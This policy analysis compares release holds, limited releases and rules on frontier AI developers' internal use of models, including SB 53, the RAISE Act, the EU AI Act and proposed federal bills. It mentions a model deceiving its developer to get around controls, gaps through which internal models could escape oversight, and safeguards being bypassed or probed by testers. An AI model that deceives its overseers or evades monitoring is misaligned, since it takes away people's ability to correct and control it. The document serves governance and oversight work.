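A hold might also make later limits on development easier to pass by getting companies and officials used to delaying finished models. AI Futures Notes says this is very possible and that people who support holds for this reason should admit it, at least to themselves. There is little evidence of this effect yet. Companies did propose slower development in the months after the 2026 holds, but Amodei's reasons were unrelated to the holds. Holds can also create opponents. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warned after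 the GPT-5.6 restriction that such moves could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models.

### Options between release and a full hold

A developer can withhold some uses, some users or some information, and each choice deals with a different danger.

| Option | Risk it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full release hold | Misuse by outsiders, and copying by followers | Outsiders can neither study the model nor defend themselves with it |
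| Limited release | Attacks that selected defenders can prepare for | Someone has to choose the defenders |
| Release with some uses blocked | Misuse in the blocked fields, and some distillation | Harmless work gets blocked too |
| Publishing results without the model | Governments and the public not knowing what exists | Few people can check the results, and rivals learn what is possible |
| Release before use in AI research | A flawed model shaping its successor, and a private lead for one company | Misusers and rivals get the model sooner |

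A limited release can leave most people without access even when the developer funds it generously. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million of free Mythos use for Glasswing and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. AI Futures Notes guesses that giving access to a few partners loses most of the benefits of a public release, because far fewer people find out what the model can do.

Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. The Hacker News describes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks. The safeguards blocked ordinary users on all 50, teams with basic defensive access on 46, and teams approved to test defences by attacking them on none. The last group completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. The level a team qualifies for therefore greatly affects what it can do with the model.

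Blocking certain uses lets a developer release a model sooner, but the blocks have to be crude at first. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards sent requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they affected biologists much more because they covered most requests in biology and chemistry. Anthropic later said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. The company also began keeping all customers' traffic with its strongest models for 30 days to help it catch misuse, which some businesses dislike. People also get around blocks, as Amazon's researchers did within days.

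These costs differ between fields. AI Futures Notes argues that defence against biological attack is probably harder than defence against hacking, but that refusing dangerous biology requests does less harm to defenders. Software engineers need a model that can find flaws so that they can fix them. Refusing requests therefore suits biology better, while limited release suits cybersecurity better.

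A full hold makes most sense when neither of these would work yet. Anthropic was close to that position in April. It said no company had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos, and the hold gave it time to build them. In later tests, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal method, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one. A hold loses most of its value once the safeguards are ready or a rival releases an equally capable model without them. GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking test within 80 days of Mythos Preview's announcement, so one company's hold may not provide much more time than that.

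Delaying release doesn't help if the main danger is the company's own use of the model. For models nearly or fully able to automate AI research, AI Futures Notes proposes that companies release them publicly before using them for that research. Problems would then show up in ordinary work, where mistakes matter less, and rivals would no longer be months behind. A model too dangerous to use even internally might also be too dangerous to train.

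Few companies would volunteer to keep a new model out of their own AI research until its release, because they would lose the advantage of using it first. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before such use is much weaker, since it doesn't require release. Under the stricter rule, any delay to release would also delay the model's use in research. Anthropic would not have been able to use Mythos Preview in its own AI research for the 15 weeks before Fable 5 came out, so holding the model back could have slowed frontier development.

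## Which rules reach the internal use of AI models?

By December 2026, California and New York had passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to assess the risks of using their own models and to send state officials a summary. The European Union's AI Act probably also covers some internal use. But none of these laws clearly gives officials the power to stop internal use. In June, the US government used export controls, rather than an AI law, to stop Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

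### What the existing rules require

| Rule | What triggers a duty | What the developer must do | Who sees the result | Can officials stop internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Being a large developer, releasing a model, using one internally, or a serious incident | Publish its safety procedures, report on each released model, summarise the risks of internal use, report incidents | The public sees the procedures and release reports; state officials see the rest | No |
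| New York, RAISE Act | The same, for models with a link to New York | Much the same, and register with the state | Much the same | No |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Selling a model or putting it into service in the EU, probably including internal use | Assess risks throughout a model's life, report serious incidents, write a detailed report when the model goes on sale | Mainly EU officials | Unclear, because the main powers concern models on the market |
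| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing compulsory | Developers may submit models for checks | Federal officials | No |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight.

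A developer must publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, which in California means making it available to a third party. For models used internally, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from that use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public can't request these summaries, because the law exempts them from California's public-records rules.

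The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer can also be liable for breaking its own framework, so its published promises have some legal force. But it writes those promises itself and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 may also miss some of the models it was meant to cover. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any reinforcement learning. That would exclude the frontier-advancing Claude models McCandlish mentioned, if his figure counts training the same way. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition.

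The duty to report incidents is narrow too. A developer has 15 days to report a loss of control, but only if it caused death or injury. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if the deception greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it to California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would not have made actual harm a condition for reporting.

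New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly the same provisions on internal use as California's law. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), the main differences are that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, requires large developers to register with the state every two years, and lacks California's protections for whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that Illinois has a similar framework.

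#### Does the EU's research exemption cover AI companies?

The AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service in the EU, and this includes supplying a system for the company's own use. The Act's rules for general-purpose models refer only to putting them on the market. But a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, counts a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A research model connected to a company's code and tools would usually be part of such a system. Kwon and Casper therefore think the Act covers most internal use in the EU, though nobody had tested this reading when they wrote.

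The Act exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. That would cover, for example, a model that safety researchers train to misbehave so they can study it. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on sale or into service. Kwon and Casper argue that using a model to speed up the development of commercial models doesn't qualify for the scientific exemption, because the aim is to make a product.

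Where a company uses a model may matter more than whether the exemption covers that use. If an American company's researchers use a model only in San Francisco, the company isn't putting it into service in the EU, so the EU AI Act probably doesn't apply until the company offers the model there.

Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. When a model goes on the market, they must also write a detailed report on it, including how they have used it to develop other models. Before then, EU officials mainly get a general description of the company's procedures, so they may not learn how the company used a model to build its successor until the successor is finished.

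#### What has the White House required?

The checks in the June order were voluntary, and so is the accord that six companies signed with the White House in September. The companies later agreed to deadlines, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each will form an internal team to monitor safety and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. These commitments don't depend on a model's release, so the accord could improve oversight of internal models, but it sets no date for the auditors to finish.

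The news site AiSeek also reported that the White House made reporting and fixing security incidents compulsory in October, with no stated penalties. Even if that is right, a company would have to report only after an incident had happened.

### Three ways a model can escape oversight

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps and attribute them to lawmakers treating AI like an ordinary product that a company finishes, checks and then sells.

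Laws often leave it unclear which internal uses they cover. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before selected partners did. Under SB 53, a public report was probably due only when the partners got access. The law also requires a developer to follow its own risk review procedures before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but it doesn't define "extensively". Anthropic checked the model before giving it to staff, but another company could have argued that those six weeks were testing and required no review.

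Internal models can also change faster than companies have to report on them. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then trains further and connects to new tools throughout February. No single change seems large enough to report, but by March the model can do much more than the one the company assessed. At the pace Anthropic's charts show, staff could also start using a model just after one quarterly summary and replace it with a stronger one before the next.

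The third gap is that officials may not know that a model exists. A laboratory funded by investors could sell nothing and use its models only to build better ones. It would have no customers to complain and no product for outside researchers to test. California doesn't require developers to register, and a laboratory with less than $500 million in revenue wouldn't have to send the state summaries of internal use. A Senate bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, data and weights, but they could use that power only on developers they knew about.

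Rules that restrict release have the least effect on a laboratory that never releases anything, and in California such a laboratory could also avoid most of the rules about internal use.

### What should companies disclose?

Regular reports could close part of the information gap. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues propose a list of questions about internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and management in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). The questions cover any model that staff use for work that shapes the company's AI research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. This makes sense because Fable 5.2 can help build its successor whether or not Anthropic also sells it.

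They would start with four questions that they think are useful and cheap to answer:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models in important fields?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the process for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

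The answer to the second question would describe the gap between internal and public models, which outsiders now have to estimate from occasional charts. The answer to the fourth would give an early sign if AI were taking over AI research. Charnock and colleagues want companies to report after any significant change in how they use internal models, and at least every 90 days. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, has separately proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

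Companies can reasonably object that such reports would reveal trade secrets. Rivals might infer from a sudden change in how a company uses its chips that a large training run had begun, and might hurry as a result. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries, sometimes after a delay, and giving the details to officials or outside evaluators in confidence. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle secrets of this kind. But the most useful evidence may also be the most sensitive, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest, so the public version could leave out a lot.

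The burden on ordinary research should be small if the rules apply only to the largest developers. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and decide who will write the reports, though they didn't estimate the burden. A worse side effect might be that companies look less carefully for problems because they would have to disclose what they found.

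Reports also depend on the company's honesty unless someone can check them. California and New York ask for summaries, not the underlying test results. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but officials would struggle to spot one without access to the model. Outside checks can find problems. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

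### Testing a model before staff use it

A stricter rule would require tests before a company's own researchers could use a model. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to require independent evaluations, and called for more examination of models before both internal and external use. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview and its promised 14-day wait are voluntary versions of such a rule, and no outsider has to approve the result.

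Such a rule needs a definite starting point, which is hard to find when people first try a model on small experiments and gradually come to rely on it. Kwon and Casper suggest basing the rule on what the model does. A test could be due once the company depends on the model's work, connects it to sensitive systems or runs it with fewer safeguards. The rule could instead require a test after the company has used a set amount of compute to run the model. Officials could check compute use more easily, but a compute threshold might cover harmless models and miss an efficient, dangerous one.

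The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement would be effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, could keep up with testing every frontier release. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private testers would.

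Testing internal models would give CAISI more work. If five developers each produced three new internal models every four months, the rate Anthropic's charts show for August to November, CAISI would have about 45 models a year to test. Requiring new tests after major changes would add to that. If CAISI fell behind, it would have to choose between approving models without proper tests and making researchers wait.

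Unlike a release hold, a test before internal use would slow research directly, though perhaps not by much. Suppose a test keeps a model from researchers for 14 days. If the model would have made their research 1.3 times as fast, the rough estimate for Fable 5, they would lose about four days' worth of work at their old pace. If it would have doubled their speed, they would lose 14 days' worth. The same delay therefore sets research back further as AI takes over more of the work, which is also when skipping the test is most dangerous.

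### Regulating the company, or the research itself

Lawmakers could also regulate the company instead of each model. Any developer that spent more than a set amount on AI research would have to secure its models, record what they do and let inspectors in. Officials would no longer need to decide whether staff were testing a model or using it, because the same duties would apply to both.

SB 53 partly regulates the whole company, since its framework covers the company's frontier models in general. But its revenue threshold is badly suited to a developer with no products. A threshold based on research spending would cover the investor-funded laboratory in the earlier example and still exclude almost every university. Even with rules for whole companies, officials would probably still want the strongest models tested, because good procedures don't prove that a particular model is safe.

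Another proposal is to limit how much AI research a company can automate, for instance by requiring a person to approve each change to a frontier training run. These checks would use up some of the time that AI saves. An official would also have to verify that people were reviewing the changes and not just clicking to approve them. Ziosi lists recursive self-improvement among the problems that California still has to address.

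Kwon and Casper mention a penalty in which officials could stop a company from releasing models until it showed that it was following the rules on internal use. A release hold may do little to slow research, but the threat of one could still make a company that needs sales follow the rules. The threat would be much less effective against a company that had no plans to sell its best models.

### Three proposals in Congress

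Three proposals for federal rules were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
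|---|---|---|---|
| When the government can act | At release, and perhaps earlier | Before release | Before internal use or release |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval for each release | Models must meet government safety standards |
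| Direct limits on automated AI research | No | No | Yes, if the regulator imposes them |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a mandatory hold on releases. A company would need a licence to release an advanced model, somewhat like the approval Chinese companies need for public AI services. If the company could use the model internally while it waited, the licence would probably widen the gap between internal and public models without slowing frontier development much.

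Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is harder to classify. The July version would let officials suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, which would have required companies' safety frameworks to cover internal and external deployment, according to a summary from Trahan's office. If the revised bill keeps the power to suspend development, officials could use it in an emergency, but the bill wouldn't routinely delay internal use.

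Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly require tests before internal use. It would also let CAISI impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit the inputs to frontier model development, such as compute. CAISI could also set minimum levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers could slow frontier development, but only if officials chose to use them. The proposals from Amodei and Pachocki would leave less to officials' discretion because the limits would be set in advance.

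*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes legislation that would include civil penalties and targeted emergency powers. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. In 2026 Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months, so companies might build several more generations of models before the tests began.

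### What can evaluators inside the companies do?

Two companies had already given outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

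OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators can see | Roughly what employees can | What falls within the agreed scope |
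| What they can publish | Their own reports, with narrow redactions | Their own findings, after redactions and possible delays |
| Whether they can block a model | No announced power | No announced power |

These arrangements deal with several of the problems in the state laws. An evaluator who works inside the company can see a model that has no release date, follow it as it changes, and compare the company's reports with its records. The evaluator can also learn whether researchers kept using a model while its release was on hold, which outsiders have mostly had to guess.

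An agreed scope of access could exclude the most important project, and a delay of a few months could make a report on an internal model out of date before anyone read it. Employee-like access reduces both problems, but six people can't watch everything that 5,300 employees and their AI agents do. Both companies also entered these agreements voluntarily.

Inspectors at American nuclear plants work on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and they are backed by a regulator. The SAFE AI Act would give AI evaluators a similar role. They would work for the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model they found unacceptably dangerous. METR's staff at Anthropic can only report what they find, leaving the company or the government to act.
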